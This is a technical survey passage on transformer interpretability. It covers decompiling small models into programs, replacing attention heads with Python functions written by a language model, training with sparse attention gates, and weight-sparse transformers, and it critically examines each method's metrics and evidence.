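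Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to the models. They think a model that relies on heuristics may contain no short program for any method to extract. But several of their results suggest other reasons why decompilation can fail.

The five generalising languages are the clearest case, because their models were 100% accurate at every length tested. One of them consists of brackets nested up to three deep. The method found programs for depths of two, four and 12, so a short program for depth three surely exists, although the model trained on it may not use that program.

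All five models depended on the normal layer norm, which can do simple things that the linear version can't. For example, it turns both (0.01, −0.01) and (5, −5) into roughly (1, −1), so a network could use it to tell which of two entries is larger, however small the difference. Replacing it with the linear version would remove this step. This may not be the only obstacle, because most of the models that had failed still needed many edges when Huang and colleagues left the layer norm in place.

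One of the five failures fits the theory, because C-RASP can't express the language, which consists of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. Huang and colleagues suggest the model may have scored so well because their tests included no especially hard inputs.

The 90% criterion is hard to meet for models that don't generalise because the program has to reproduce their predictions on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including their mistakes on long ones. Huang and colleagues repeated the test on six models that were almost perfect up to 50 tokens and poor at 101 to 150. When they compared predictions only up to 50 tokens, three of the six became decompilable, so the first failure didn't show that those three lacked a simple method for short inputs. The other three still had a match accuracy near zero.

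Some models never learned their task. The addition model was right on only 50% of inputs even at training lengths, so its failure is weak evidence about generalisation. By contrast, one formal-language model narrowly missed the cutoff for generalising, scoring 88.3% on the longest inputs.

For each task, Huang and colleagues tried up to 108 combinations of size and training settings and kept the model that generalised best, so eight successes out of eight don't mean that a typical model will decompile. They also trained ten models per task with different random seeds and found that generalising and decompiling didn't always go together. On the task of copying lists in which no pair of neighbours repeats, all ten models generalised but only seven decompiled. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, none generalised, yet two decompiled.

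A failed decompilation therefore shows only that this search found no sufficiently accurate program. Researchers could estimate how often the search misses an existing program by running it on networks whose programs they know. For the related problem of locating circuits, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) recommends models with circuits known by construction as the clearest ground truth. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) offers a computable test of whether a C-RASP program exists for a regular language, and all 17 languages in these experiments are regular. The test would distinguish tasks that have no such program from tasks where the model or the search failed to find one.

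### What a 90% match shows

The criterion is strict about tokens, since a single different token makes the whole input a mismatch. For lists of 50 numbers, a 90% match requires agreement on about 99.8% of tokens if errors are independent. But the mismatches may not be random. If test lengths are spread evenly up to 150 tokens, a program could disagree with the model on every input longer than 135 tokens and still pass. Reporting the match separately for each range of lengths would reveal this.

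The figures for the copying program are also hard to reconcile. The program is reportedly right on 100% of inputs and the model on at least 99% in every length range, so they should agree on at least 99% of inputs. They reportedly agree on only 94%, presumably because the figures come from different measurements.

Even if a program matched a model's outputs perfectly, the model might work differently. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) describes two RASP programs that detect an "a" followed by a "b", one with a joint rule and the other by combining two separate conditions. After compilation, they gave identical outputs on all 30 test strings. Sun and Toneva cite a more general result by Méloux and colleagues that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits.

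Decompilation provides more evidence than matching outputs alone because, under the layer-norm assumption, the program starts as an exact rewriting of the model's weights. Each remaining `select` corresponds to a head in the model. The link between program and model is weaker wherever the method refits an MLP or inserts a library rule, since it checks those changes only by their effect on the predictions.

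The method can also distinguish models that behave alike. In one training run on lists with no repeated pairs, the program from an early checkpoint matched pairs using attention alone. By the end of training, an MLP was combining three neighbouring tokens, although accuracy had barely changed.

### Programs and circuits

A circuit that shows links between positions usually describes one type of input. In the copying task, the number to copy can be anywhere in the list, so a circuit that covers all lists of a given length needs links from every position. A longer list needs a new circuit. The program replaces these links with one condition, that the sender's previous token equals the receiver's current token. It also specifies what each remaining head does, while a circuit shows only which connections matter.

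Programs also leave out where in the network a computation happens. The ten models for finding the most frequent letter had seven different pruned graphs but all gave the same program. This makes models easier to compare, but someone who wants to edit a particular head still needs the graph.

Huang and colleagues tested whether programs matched the models only on inputs of up to 150 tokens, so their results don't show that a program describes the model on longer inputs, even if the program can run on them. A rule such as "one position back" works at any length, but a learned table of positions has a fixed size.

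### Small models with absolute positions

The method applies to models that add a learned vector for each absolute position to the token's vector, as GPT-2 does. The residual stream therefore starts as a sum of `token` and `pos` terms. Most current language models encode positions differently, so the translation would have to change for them. The models in these experiments had at most four layers, four heads per layer and 256 dimensions, and each learned a single task.

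In their conference slides, Huang and colleagues say that a whole language model probably can't become a short program, because its training covers too many tasks. They think it may still contain short programs for particular tasks, as the presence of induction heads suggests, but they haven't tested this. A more modest option is to replace individual heads in a language model with programs.

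## Replacing attention heads in language models with Python functions

To replace an attention head with a program, researchers write a function that computes the head's attention weights from the text, then run the model using those weights instead of the ones computed from the head's queries and keys. In this section, an edge is a link from one token position to another through one attention head.

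### Fixed patterns in translation models

The idea has a precedent in machine translation, where many trained heads attend to a neighbouring word. Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, fixed seven of the eight heads in each layer of the encoder, the half of the model that reads the source sentence. One fixed head always attended to the previous token, another to the next, and a third to all earlier tokens, with more weight on the closer ones. In English-to-German translation, the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with a reference translation, out of 100) fell from 25.02 to 24.63. In Vietnamese-to-English translation, with only 133,000 training sentences, it rose from 26.15 to 29.16. Fixing the eighth head as well made almost no difference.

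*Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (You, Sun and Iyyer, 2020) also hard-coded the heads through which the decoder reads its own output. Each head's weights formed a bell curve around the previous, current or next token. On one English–German dataset, this scored 30.3, compared with 30.0 for learned attention. Hard-coding the heads through which the decoder reads the source sentence as well lowered the score to 21.1, but using a single learned head for this purpose brought it back to about 28. The source word that matters next depends on the sentence, so position alone predicts it poorly.

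Both teams trained their models with the fixed patterns already in place, so the other components could adapt. You et al. found signs of this adaptation when they removed the MLPs from four-layer models, which lowered BLEU by 3.2 points with fixed attention and 1.8 points with learned attention. These studies therefore show that a network can work without most learned attention patterns, but they don't describe the heads of a network that has learned its own patterns.

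In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) studied pretrained models such as BERT, which reads text in both directions. They replaced individual heads' attention matrices with each head's average over many texts, froze the model and trained a small classifier on its internal vectors. Replacing half of the heads rarely hurt performance. Replacing all of them lowered it by 8% on average, with larger drops for stronger models.

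They also tried setting the matrices to zero, which removes the heads. At finding names in text, one model scored 0.92 with normal attention, 0.89 with average matrices and 0.57 with zeros. At recognising paraphrases, it scored 0.85, 0.82 and 0.80. The second task is a weak test of the average matrices, because the model did nearly as well without attention.

### Having a language model write the functions

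Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, replace heads with functions that read the text, so the weights can change from one sentence to the next. Their method has six steps:

1. Run the model on short, simple children's stories from a dataset called TinyStories, and record each head's attention weights.
2. Keep the largest 2.5% of the weights and list them, with their pairs of tokens, in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens.
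3. Ask another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, for a Python function that takes the text and returns a full attention matrix.
4. Run the function and score its matrix against the real one. A function that doesn't run scores zero.
5. Show Claude the texts on which the function did best and worst, ask for one revision, and keep whichever version scores higher on new texts.
6. Try the functions written for other heads too, and assign each head the one that fits it best.

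An earlier page about the project, Hayes, Andreas and Li, in *ViewLLM*, gives several examples of such functions. This one is slightly simplified:

```
def punctuation_attention(words):
    n = len(words)
    out = np.zeros((n, n))
    for i in range(n):
        later = [j for j in range(i+1, n) if words[j] in ".,;:!?"]
        for j in later or [i]:
            out[i, j] = 1
    return out / out.sum(axis=1, keepdims=True)
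```

In one possible rule, each position divides its attention equally among all later punctuation marks, or attends to itself if there are none. This rule could fit a head in BERT but not one in GPT-2, where positions cannot attend to later ones.

Hayes and colleagues applied the method to all 144 heads of BERT-base, 144 of GPT-2-small, 704 of TinyLlama-1.1B and 672 of Llama-3B. The cost for all four models was about $150, or nine cents per head.

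The paper gives three program counts. Claude wrote fewer than 4,000 candidates, and the final library contains 1,664 programs, one for each head. The abstract's count of fewer than 1,000 covers only GPT-2 and the two Llama models, which have 1,520 heads in total. It probably counts the distinct programs that fit at least one head best, since one program can be used for many heads.

### Intersection over union

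The score is called intersection over union (IoU). For each pair of positions, it compares the real weight $A_{ij}$ with the program's weight $\hat{A}_{ij}$:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})} .$$

Suppose a head has the weights on the left for the three tokens "Tom ran home", and a program always attends to the first token:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\ 0.8&0.2&0\\ 0.6&0.3&0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\ 1&0&0\\ 1&0&0 \end{pmatrix} .$$

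The smaller weights sum to 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.4. The larger ones sum to 1 + (1 + 0.2) + (1 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 3.6, so the score is 2.4/3.6 ≈ 0.67. A program that attends to the previous token, or to the first token when there is no previous one, would score 2.1/3.9 ≈ 0.54.

The score is stricter than it may seem. If every row sums to one and the program puts a fraction $p$ of the weight in the right places, the score is $p/(2-p)$. Here $p$ is 0.8, so the score is about 0.67. A score of 0.40 means that 57% of the weight is in the right places, and a score of 0.79 means that 88% is.

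Hayes and colleagues report that the best programs score an average of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B. They suggest that heads in larger models are more specialized. However, an appendix gives lower means of 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama, and according to the abstract no model has a median above about 70%. BERT's heads were the hardest to fit.

If the scores for Llama-3B's heads have a mean of 79% and a median of 70%, the better half must average at least 88%. That is hard to reconcile with another appendix, which describes this model's scores as generally moderate and contrasts them with GPT-2's closer matches. It is therefore safer to assume that a typical head's best program scores between 60% and 70%. A substantial fraction of heads score below 40%.

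### Programs written for other heads

For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads (all but about six) and 99.9% of TinyLlama's (all but about one), another program in the library fit better than the one written for that head. Choosing the best program from the whole library for each head raised the mean score by 0.15 in GPT-2 and 0.39 in TinyLlama.

Hayes and colleagues take this to mean that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. It also suggests that Claude often misread the evidence about the head it was given. The method is closer to matching each head to a catalogue of several hundred patterns than to explaining it individually. A program's description of its purpose may therefore be misleading when the program is matched to a head other than the one it was written for.

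Trying many programs makes it more likely that one will match a head by chance, so a builder should choose the program on one set of texts and report its score on another. Checking the runner-up also helps. If two quite different rules score 0.71 and 0.70, the scores are too close to show which one describes the head.

### Putting the programs into the model

A good score shows only that a program's attention matrix resembles the head's, so Hayes and colleagues also ran the models with programs in place of the heads' attention weights, starting with the highest-scoring heads. They measured perplexity, which reflects how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing evenly among ten tokens. They report an average increase as low as 16% when a quarter of the heads were replaced. They measured this on TinyStories, the same kind of text from which the programs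 were derived.

They also tested the models on six sets of multiple-choice questions about science and everyday situations. Replacing up to 30–40% of the heads did not significantly lower the models' scores.

Two controls help interpret these numbers. In the first, each head received a program from the wrong category, such as a syntactic rule for a head that attends to the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced, so arbitrary attention patterns evidently ruin a model's predictions. But this control is easy to beat, because a wrong program can do more harm than no program by filling a head's output with content from the wrong tokens.

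The second control sets the outputs of the same heads to zero, in the same order. It is more informative than the first because it shows whether a program contributes anything.

| Model | Perplexity, program compared with deletion | Benchmarks, program compared with deletion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Program better at every level tested | Nearly the same until about half of the heads are gone |
| TinyLlama | The same until about a quarter of the heads are gone, then program better | Nearly the same until about a third are gone |
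| Llama-3B | Program better at every level tested | Program better |

GPT-2's benchmark results with 30–40% of heads replaced are therefore no evidence that the programs work, since the model did about as well with those heads deleted. The perplexity results are better evidence, because there the programs beat deletion from the lowest replacement level up. For TinyLlama, the programs do no better than deletion on either test when fewer than about a quarter of the heads are replaced. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that programs and deletion work equally well for the heads that are easiest to remove. They add that the slight improvements in question answering at low replacement levels may come from pruning.

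Benchmarks can miss damage that perplexity reveals. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) removed heads from Llama-3.1-8B at a pruning ratio of 25%. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell only from 67.3% to 63.1%, while perplexity rose from 7.71 to 20.55.

A builder can combine the program and deletion results into one number, the share of the deletion damage that the program avoids:

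$$R = 1 - \frac{\text{increase in perplexity with the program}}{\text{increase in perplexity with deletion}} .$$

If deleting a group of heads raises perplexity by 40% and replacing them with programs raises it by 16%, $R$ is 0.6. If both raise it by 2%, $R$ is zero, even though the increase is small. When deletion barely raises perplexity, $R$ is too noisy to show whether a program is good.

The average attention matrices used by Hassid and colleagues would be another useful control. An average matrix captures patterns such as attending to the first or previous token, but it doesn't change with the text. If a program did no better than the average matrix of the head it replaces, the parts of its code that process words would add nothing.

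### Heads that attend to the first token

Deletion does so well partly because many heads put most of their attention weight on the first token. A head that finds nothing relevant can put its weight on a start marker, as in Tracr's compiled heads, or on an ordinary first token. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. When its value vector is close to zero, as it often is, a head that attends only to the sink adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

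Programs that attend to the first token make up a substantial fraction of the best fits in GPT-2, especially in the early layers. They easily get high scores, so they are among the first to replace attention heads. Hayes and colleagues conclude from TinyLlama's results that the earliest replacements are largely attention sinks that contribute little to the model. They also found that programs with higher scores cause smaller increases in perplexity, but sinks could explain part of this pattern because they are easy both to describe and to remove.

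The score also treats all attention weight equally, regardless of the values being weighted, so a program can score high without reproducing the head's output. Suppose a position gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token, whose value is 0, and 0.1 to a name, whose value is 30. The head's output is 3. A program that puts all its attention on the first token scores 0.9/1.1 ≈ 0.82 for this position, but its output is 0, the same as if the head had been deleted.

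The prompt may add to the problem because it lists only 2.5% of a head's edges, which is about 126 of the 5,050 edges a GPT-2 head has in a 100-token story. If every position attends mainly to the first token, those edges fill 100 places on the list, leaving about 26 to show Claude what else the head does.

A head that attends to a sink may still affect the model's performance. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) set heads to zero in 14 models, choosing the heads separately for each input. On average, they could remove 12% of the heads while keeping accuracy on a broad knowledge test within 1% of the original. Selecting heads by their attention to the first token identified fewer than 5% as removable. For most models, the most reliable sign that a head could be removed was a small output compared with the other heads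 in its layer. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that removing heads with similar sink scores can have opposite effects on performance. Builders should therefore measure the size of a head's output and the effect of deleting it before explaining the head with a first-token program.

### What the programs leave unexplained

A program determines only which tokens an attention head attends to, while the head's values and the MLPs remain neural. The query and key matrices hold about a sixth of the weights in each GPT-2 layer, so using programs for a quarter of the heads replaces about 4% of the layer's weights with code.

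The code itself may not be fully transparent either. Claude could use the language-processing library spaCy, whose modern parsers are themselves neural networks, and one of the *ViewLLM* examples uses a parser to link words that depend on each other grammatically. A parser that reads the whole sentence could also let later words affect which earlier tokens a position attends to, which GPT-2's own heads can't do. A builder can prevent this by running the program separately for each position, using only the text up to that point.

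A head may also behave differently outside children's stories. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 on a broad range of text. One head, which earlier work had described as measuring the width of lines, also links the parts of long words and of years such as 1776, which the model splits into "1" and "776". Among years, it unexpectedly responded strongly only to those from 1000 to 1986. A program based on simple stories could miss several of these behaviours and still get a high score.

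Some attention patterns are hard to predict from the words alone. In a text about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues found a head that attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". The head was responding partly to information about Zambia, which an earlier head had copied to the position of the "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight on the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A Python function that predicts this pattern from the text would also have to reproduce the earlier head's copying.

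## Removing most attention links from a pretrained language model

An attention head that attends a little to every token position is hard to describe, with a Python function or otherwise. Draye and colleagues address this by continuing to train an existing language model with a penalty on attention links, until it predicts text almost as well as before with less than half a per cent of them. In this section, an edge is a link from one token position to another through one attention head.

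Draye and colleagues illustrate the penalty's effect with two small transformers trained to add two-digit numbers. Each has four layers with one attention head per layer, and only one model was trained with the penalty on links. Both get the published examples right. In the ordinary model, information about each digit spreads over all the positions, and no procedure is visible. In the sparse model, each digit of the answer attends in the first layer to the digits it has to add, and in the second layer to the carry, if there is one. For 27 + 15, the tens digit of the answer would attend to the 2 and the 1 and then to the carry. For 27 + 12, it would skip the second step because there is no carry.

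In 27 + 12, the tens digit of the sum still depends on the ones digits, even though the edge between them is missing. Changing the 12 to 15 would add the edge. Whether an edge exists depends on the contents of both its ends, so a missing edge can also convey information, in this case that there is no carry.

### Sparsity for speed and sparsity for reading

Most research on sparse attention aims to save time and memory. Ordinary attention compares every pair of tokens, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. One remedy is a window, which lets each token attend only to its neighbours. *Why Attend to Everything?* (2026) points out that windows miss important long-range links when added to a pretrained model. Another remedy is top-*k* selection, which keeps the *k* most relevant senders for each query (a receiving position in one head). In the same paper's tests, top-*k* selection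 raised perplexity by 5 to 10 points at high sparsity. *HySparse* (2026) explains that errors can accumulate over long outputs when sparsity is added only after training, while methods that include the selection in training choose more useful tokens.

Removing half of the links is worthwhile for speed, but it does little to help a reader understand the model. *Why Attend to Everything?* sorts tokens into groups, and with four groups each token still attends to half of the distant tokens. One head has 131,328 links in a 512-token text, so removing half would still leave more than 65,000.

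A fixed *k* simplifies computation because every query takes the same amount of work, but it makes the attention graph harder to read. A head that detects something rare has nothing to detect at most positions, yet top-*k* still gives it *k* edges at each one. With *k* = 1, each head has 64 edges in a 64-token text, which is 7 to 14 times the average in Draye and colleagues' sparse GPT-2. If a position needs four senders, *k* = 1 also removes three of them. Entmax, a family of alternatives to softmax, lets the number of senders vary with the input, and *AdaSplash-2*, by Gonçalves, Pitorro and colleagues, makes it faster to compute. However, entmax weights sum to one, so every query still has at least one sender.

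Draye and colleagues' method lets a query have no attention links. It still has to compute every attention score before it can close a gate, so attention still takes a lot of compute.

### Gates from a model of moving objects

The gates come from *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024), which describes a transformer that predicts how the objects in a scene will move. Two billiard balls affect each other only when they are about to collide, so the graph of influences at a single moment has few edges, while a graph of every influence that could ever occur would connect nearly everything.

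Lei and colleagues argue that soft attention can't reliably supply this graph. A soft model can predict well as long as the relevant object gets some weight, and training doesn't force that weight to be the largest, so any cutoff may drop a real influence or keep a false one. Training with gates and a penalty discourages both errors, since unnecessary edges increase the penalty and missing causes increase the prediction error.

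In a simulation, researchers know which objects influence which, so they can compare the learned graph with the true one. Lei and colleagues counted the edges on which the two differ. In a version of the game Pong, the average was 1.51 for SPARTAN and 6.37 for an ordinary transformer. In a physics simulation with balls, ladders and cannons, the averages were 1.17 and 6.29. SPARTAN's predictions were also slightly better in both. The comparison gave the ordinary transformer an advantage, because Lei and colleagues chose its cutoff using the true graphs. Nobody knows the true graph for a language model, so the sparse language models have not been tested this way.

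SPARTAN penalises routes through the network as well as direct links. If $A^l$ is the matrix of open gates in layer $l$ and $I$ is the identity matrix, the product

$$\bar A = (A^L + I)\cdots(A^2 + I)(A^1 + I)$$

counts the routes from each sender to each receiver. Suppose object 1 informs object 2 in the first layer, and object 2 informs object 3 in the second. Neither layer links 1 to 3, but the product contains one route between them. Draye and colleagues add up the edges layer by layer instead, so a reader of their graphs has to trace such routes separately.

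### A gate on every pair

For each head, the method draws a gate $A_{ij}$ for receiver $i$ and sender $j$, and multiplies the ordinary attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ by it:

$$A_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big), \qquad r_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ turns the product of query and key into the probability that the gate is open. The gates use the same queries and keys as the attention weights, so they add no parameters, but they can separate senders much more sharply. GPT-2 divides each product by 8 before the softmax, while the gate uses the undivided product. If one sender has a product of 8 and another has −8, their attention weights differ only by a factor of 7.4, but their gates open with probabilities of 0.9997 and 0.0003.

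Every forward pass uses gates of exactly zero or one, and Gumbel-softmax supplies the gradients. This prevents the network from learning to rely on half-open gates, as happened in the Transformer Programs whose accuracy collapsed on extraction. The penalty is the expected number of edges, so three gates that are open with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 count as 1.5 edges.

Leaving the remaining attention weights as they are avoids two problems. Renormalising them would mean dividing by zero if all of a query's gates were shut, and it would inflate a weak link if no other link survived. For example, if a head puts 0.95 of its weight on the first token, as an attention sink, and 0.05 on a name, closing the gate to the first token and renormalising would raise the name's weight to 1, twenty times what the later layers received during training. *SpargeAttention2* (2026) separates the error of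 a sparse attention layer into the error from dropping some senders and the error from rescaling the others. Without renormalisation, only the error from dropping senders remains.

The drawback is that a sender whose gate is shut still affects the other senders' weights through the softmax total. Here, the first token keeps the name's weight at 0.05 in this way.

Sampling gates in a pretrained model disrupts it at first because some useful gates start closed. Draye and colleagues found that the models recovered within a small number of training steps. Adding a positive constant inside the sigmoid can reduce this initial disruption by opening all the gates.

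### Removing edges only while the loss allows it

With a fixed penalty, someone has to guess its strength, and Lei and colleagues found that too high a value left their model with no connections at all. Both methods therefore minimise the number of edges subject to a limit on the prediction loss:

$$\max_{\lambda > 0}\; \min_{\theta}\; \Big[\sum_l \mathbb{E}\,|A_l| + \lambda\,\big(L(\theta) - L_{\text{target}}\big)\Big] .$$

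Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $L$ for its loss. Training alternates between updating $\theta$ and updating the multiplier $\lambda$. While the loss is above the target, $\lambda$ grows and accuracy matters more. Once the loss falls below the target, $\lambda$ shrinks and the pressure to remove edges increases. When OLMo's loss jumped about a quarter of the way through training, this pressure eased automatically until the model recovered. A looser target speeds up training but risks a worse model.

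Draye and colleagues trained all the weights of GPT-2. For OLMo-7B, they used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original matrix and trains a correction that is the product of two thin matrices. They used rank 400, so the correction to each of OLMo's square attention matrices has about a fifth as many parameters as the original. This was enough to make the attention sparse. However, *Why Attend to Everything?* found in separate experiments that LoRA lowered alignment scores at every learning rate tried, so anyone who sparsifies a chat model this way should repeat its safety tests.

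They also found it helpful to add a distillation loss, which compares the sparse model's predictions with the original's. The loss limit concerns only the probability of the actual next token. Two models can assign the same probability to that token but different probabilities to all the others, and distillation discourages such differences. Training took about 14 days, on one H100 GPU for GPT-2 and eight for OLMo.

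### How many edges are left

The final loss of both models was within 0.01 of the target. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the targets allow it to rise by about 2% for GPT-2 and 4% for OLMo:

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per text | 64 | 512 |
| Loss, original and target | 3.48 and 3.50 | 2.25 and 2.29 |
| Perplexity, original and at target | 32.5 and 33.1 | 9.5 and 9.9 |
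| Edges kept | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Edges per query, if 100% means all pairs | 0.14 | 2.25 |
| Edges per query, if 100% means permitted pairs | 0.07 | 1.13 |

The last two rows differ because Draye and colleagues don't say whether their percentages are of all pairs of positions or only of the possible ones, which are about half the total because a position can't attend to later ones. On either reading, a GPT-2 head usually sends nothing to a given position, while an OLMo head has between one and slightly over two edges per position on average. The claim that top-*k* can't reach this sparsity even with *k* = 1 therefore holds for GPT-2 but not for OLMo.

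Keeping only a small percentage of the edges can still leave a large graph. GPT-2, with 144 heads, has about 660 or 1,300 edges between heads on a 64-token text. OLMo, with 1,024 heads, has roughly 590,000 or 1.2 million on a 512-token text. The sparse OLMo largely keeps the original's scores on a range of benchmarks, but its graph is too large for a person to read in full.

### Smaller circuits for single prompts

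Draye and colleagues therefore looked for the circuit behind one prediction at a time. They used activation patching, which requires two versions of a prompt. In the "greater than" task, the clean version is a sentence about something that lasted from 1363 to 13__, which the model should continue with a number above 63. The corrupted version replaces 1363 with 1301. They replaced each component's activation on the clean prompt with its activation on the corrupted one, and ranked the components by how much this changed the model's preference for the right answers. Then they found the smallest set of top-ranked components that preserved 90% of that preference with the rest frozen.

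On a task of copying a string of letters, this took 9 heads in the sparse GPT-2 and 61 in the original. The 9 heads also look more like textbook induction heads, with each token attending to one earlier token at a fixed distance. The other tasks included finding the recipient of a gift ("Mary and John went to the park. Mary gave a ball to ...") and, for OLMo, completing the documentation of a function. Across these tasks, the circuits of the sparse models had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

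The sparse models' circuits have fewer edges partly because the models themselves do. The sparse GPT-2 has at least 230 times fewer edges than the original, and the sparse OLMo at least 110 times fewer. The number of heads in the circuits is better evidence, because the penalty isn't based on the number of heads. Ranking components one at a time may also exaggerate the size of the original models' circuits, because two heads that do the same job can both rank low.

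These figures use a separate ranking for each sentence. When Draye and colleagues averaged the rankings over many sentences of the same task, the results were mostly similar, but on "greater than" the sparse GPT-2 needed more heads than the original. They suspect that the sparse model uses different circuits for different sentences. If so, someone who has understood the circuit for one sentence may have to analyze the next sentence from scratch.

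### Finding the heads that connect two features

A circuit of heads shows where information travels but not what it is about. For that, Draye and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, which stand in for a model's MLPs. A transcoder turns the input $h_\ell$ of the MLP in layer $\ell$ into a long list of features $z_\ell$, of which only a few are active at a time, and uses them to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

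$$z_\ell = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell} h_\ell + b_\ell), \qquad \hat m_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'} z_\ell + b'_{\ell'} .$$

The transcoder for GPT-2 has 24,576 features in each layer for an input of 768 numbers. Because one feature can write to many layers, the transcoder doesn't need a separate copy of the same concept in every layer.

An attribution graph shows how the active features influenced one another, and finally the prediction, on a particular prompt. To calculate the influence of one feature on another, researchers freeze the attention weights and the other non-linear steps at the values they had on that prompt. What remains is linear, so the influence is a product

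$$a = f\, J\, g ,$$

where $f$ is what the first feature writes, $g$ is what the second one reads, and $J$ describes how the frozen network carries a signal between them. This leaves open which attention heads did the carrying. One can block a single head and calculate the product again. If it falls from 10 to 4, that head accounts for 6.

In an ordinary model, one feature's influence on another may be spread across dozens of heads. Draye and colleagues compared ten attribution graphs and found that accounting for 90% of the influence between two features took on average 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse GPT-2 than in the original. The calculation took minutes per graph instead of hours because closed gates contribute exactly zero and can be skipped.

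The main example is the prompt *The opposite of "large" is "*, which the model should complete with "small". After pruning, 82 features remain, and most belong to four groups: opposites, size, text in quotation marks and the answer itself. In the sparse model, five query–key pairs carry 80% of the influence from the size features to the answer. All five run in parallel, directly from the word "large" to the last position. In the original model, it takes more than forty heads to carry the same share.

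Since the attention weights are frozen, the graph doesn't show why the five heads attend to "large", so Draye and colleagues traced which features feed the heads' queries and keys. The queries respond mainly to the open quotation mark at the end, and the keys to features of both size and opposition. So the position of "large" already holds the information that the sentence needs an opposite, and the heads pass on something closer to "opposite of large" than to the word alone. If this explanation is right, closing those five edges should remove most of the lead "small" has over other answers.

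A token's position is generally a poor guide to what a head takes from it. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues found only a weak relationship between input words and the internal vectors at the same positions on three text classification tasks, whether or not the attention was sparse. A short list of edges therefore reveals little about content without something like the transcoder's features, and transcoders can themselves misrepresent a model. Training them also takes a lot of compute, which is why Draye and colleagues used them only for GPT-2. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, avoid this training by tracing circuits through the MLPs' own neurons. About a hundred neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject–verb agreement.

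### Explaining a model by changing it

Barez and colleagues, whose survey Draye co-wrote, list attention-sparse training among the methods that make a model interpretable by design. However, the sparse GPT-2 may not work the same way as the original. Draye and colleagues write that the training lets a model reorganise its connections, so two versions with almost the same loss may compute their predictions differently. *SpargeAttention2* reports a related change in a diffusion model, whose underlying attention weights became more concentrated after fine-tuning with sparse attention. The procedure is most useful to someone who plans to deploy the sparse model, because the circuits are then those of the model people use.

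Even in that model, an open gate's sender may not have been the only suitable one. *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention: Why Random Gates Are Hard to Beat* (2026) studies gates that are trained together with the queries, keys and values, so the rest of the network can adapt to whatever the gates select. The same concern applies to Draye and colleagues' gates, which share their queries and keys with the attention weights. As with the rules for agents, a second copy trained with the same number of randomly placed edges would be a useful control.

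A better way to understand the original model may be to leave it unchanged and build a sparse description of its attention. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a replacement for each attention layer that splits the layer's heads into smaller units. The paper reports cleaner versions of known patterns such as induction heads. However, the replacement may not compute its output in the same way as the original layer.

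The language-model results come from texts of 64 and 512 tokens, and Draye and colleagues say that tasks with very dense or long-range attention need further study. A summary of a long report, for example, may depend on hundreds of passages. The model then either keeps many edges or gathers the information step by step through intermediate positions, which gives each layer fewer edges but makes the routes longer.

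Draye and colleagues measure interpretability by counting heads, edges and query–key pairs. They didn't test whether people understand the sparse model better, for instance by asking them to predict from its graph how a changed prompt would alter the answer. Such a test would also have to account for the value matrices and MLPs, which the gates leave as dense as before. They suggest combining their method with training that sets most of the weights to zero.

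## Training language models with few nonzero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, make the weights themselves sparse by setting nearly all of them to zero. In an ordinary transformer, a neuron can read from every channel (vector entry) of the residual stream, so the model can spread a concept over many channels and neurons. Giving each neuron only a few connections limits this spreading. In this section, an edge is a single nonzero weight unless stated otherwise.

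### Keeping only the largest weights

Gao and colleagues train GPT-2-style transformers on Python code that larger language models wrote. At each training step, the optimiser updates all the weights. The method then keeps the same fraction of weights in every matrix, choosing those with the largest absolute values, and sets the rest to zero. The optimiser still computes gradients for the zeroed weights, so a zeroed weight can become nonzero again, but only if a single update makes it large enough to be kept.

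Training starts with a dense model, and the number of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remains nonzero. Gao and colleagues found this annealing very helpful, although the model is denser than they want for half of training. They also tried the random gates of Louizos and colleagues, which gave slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

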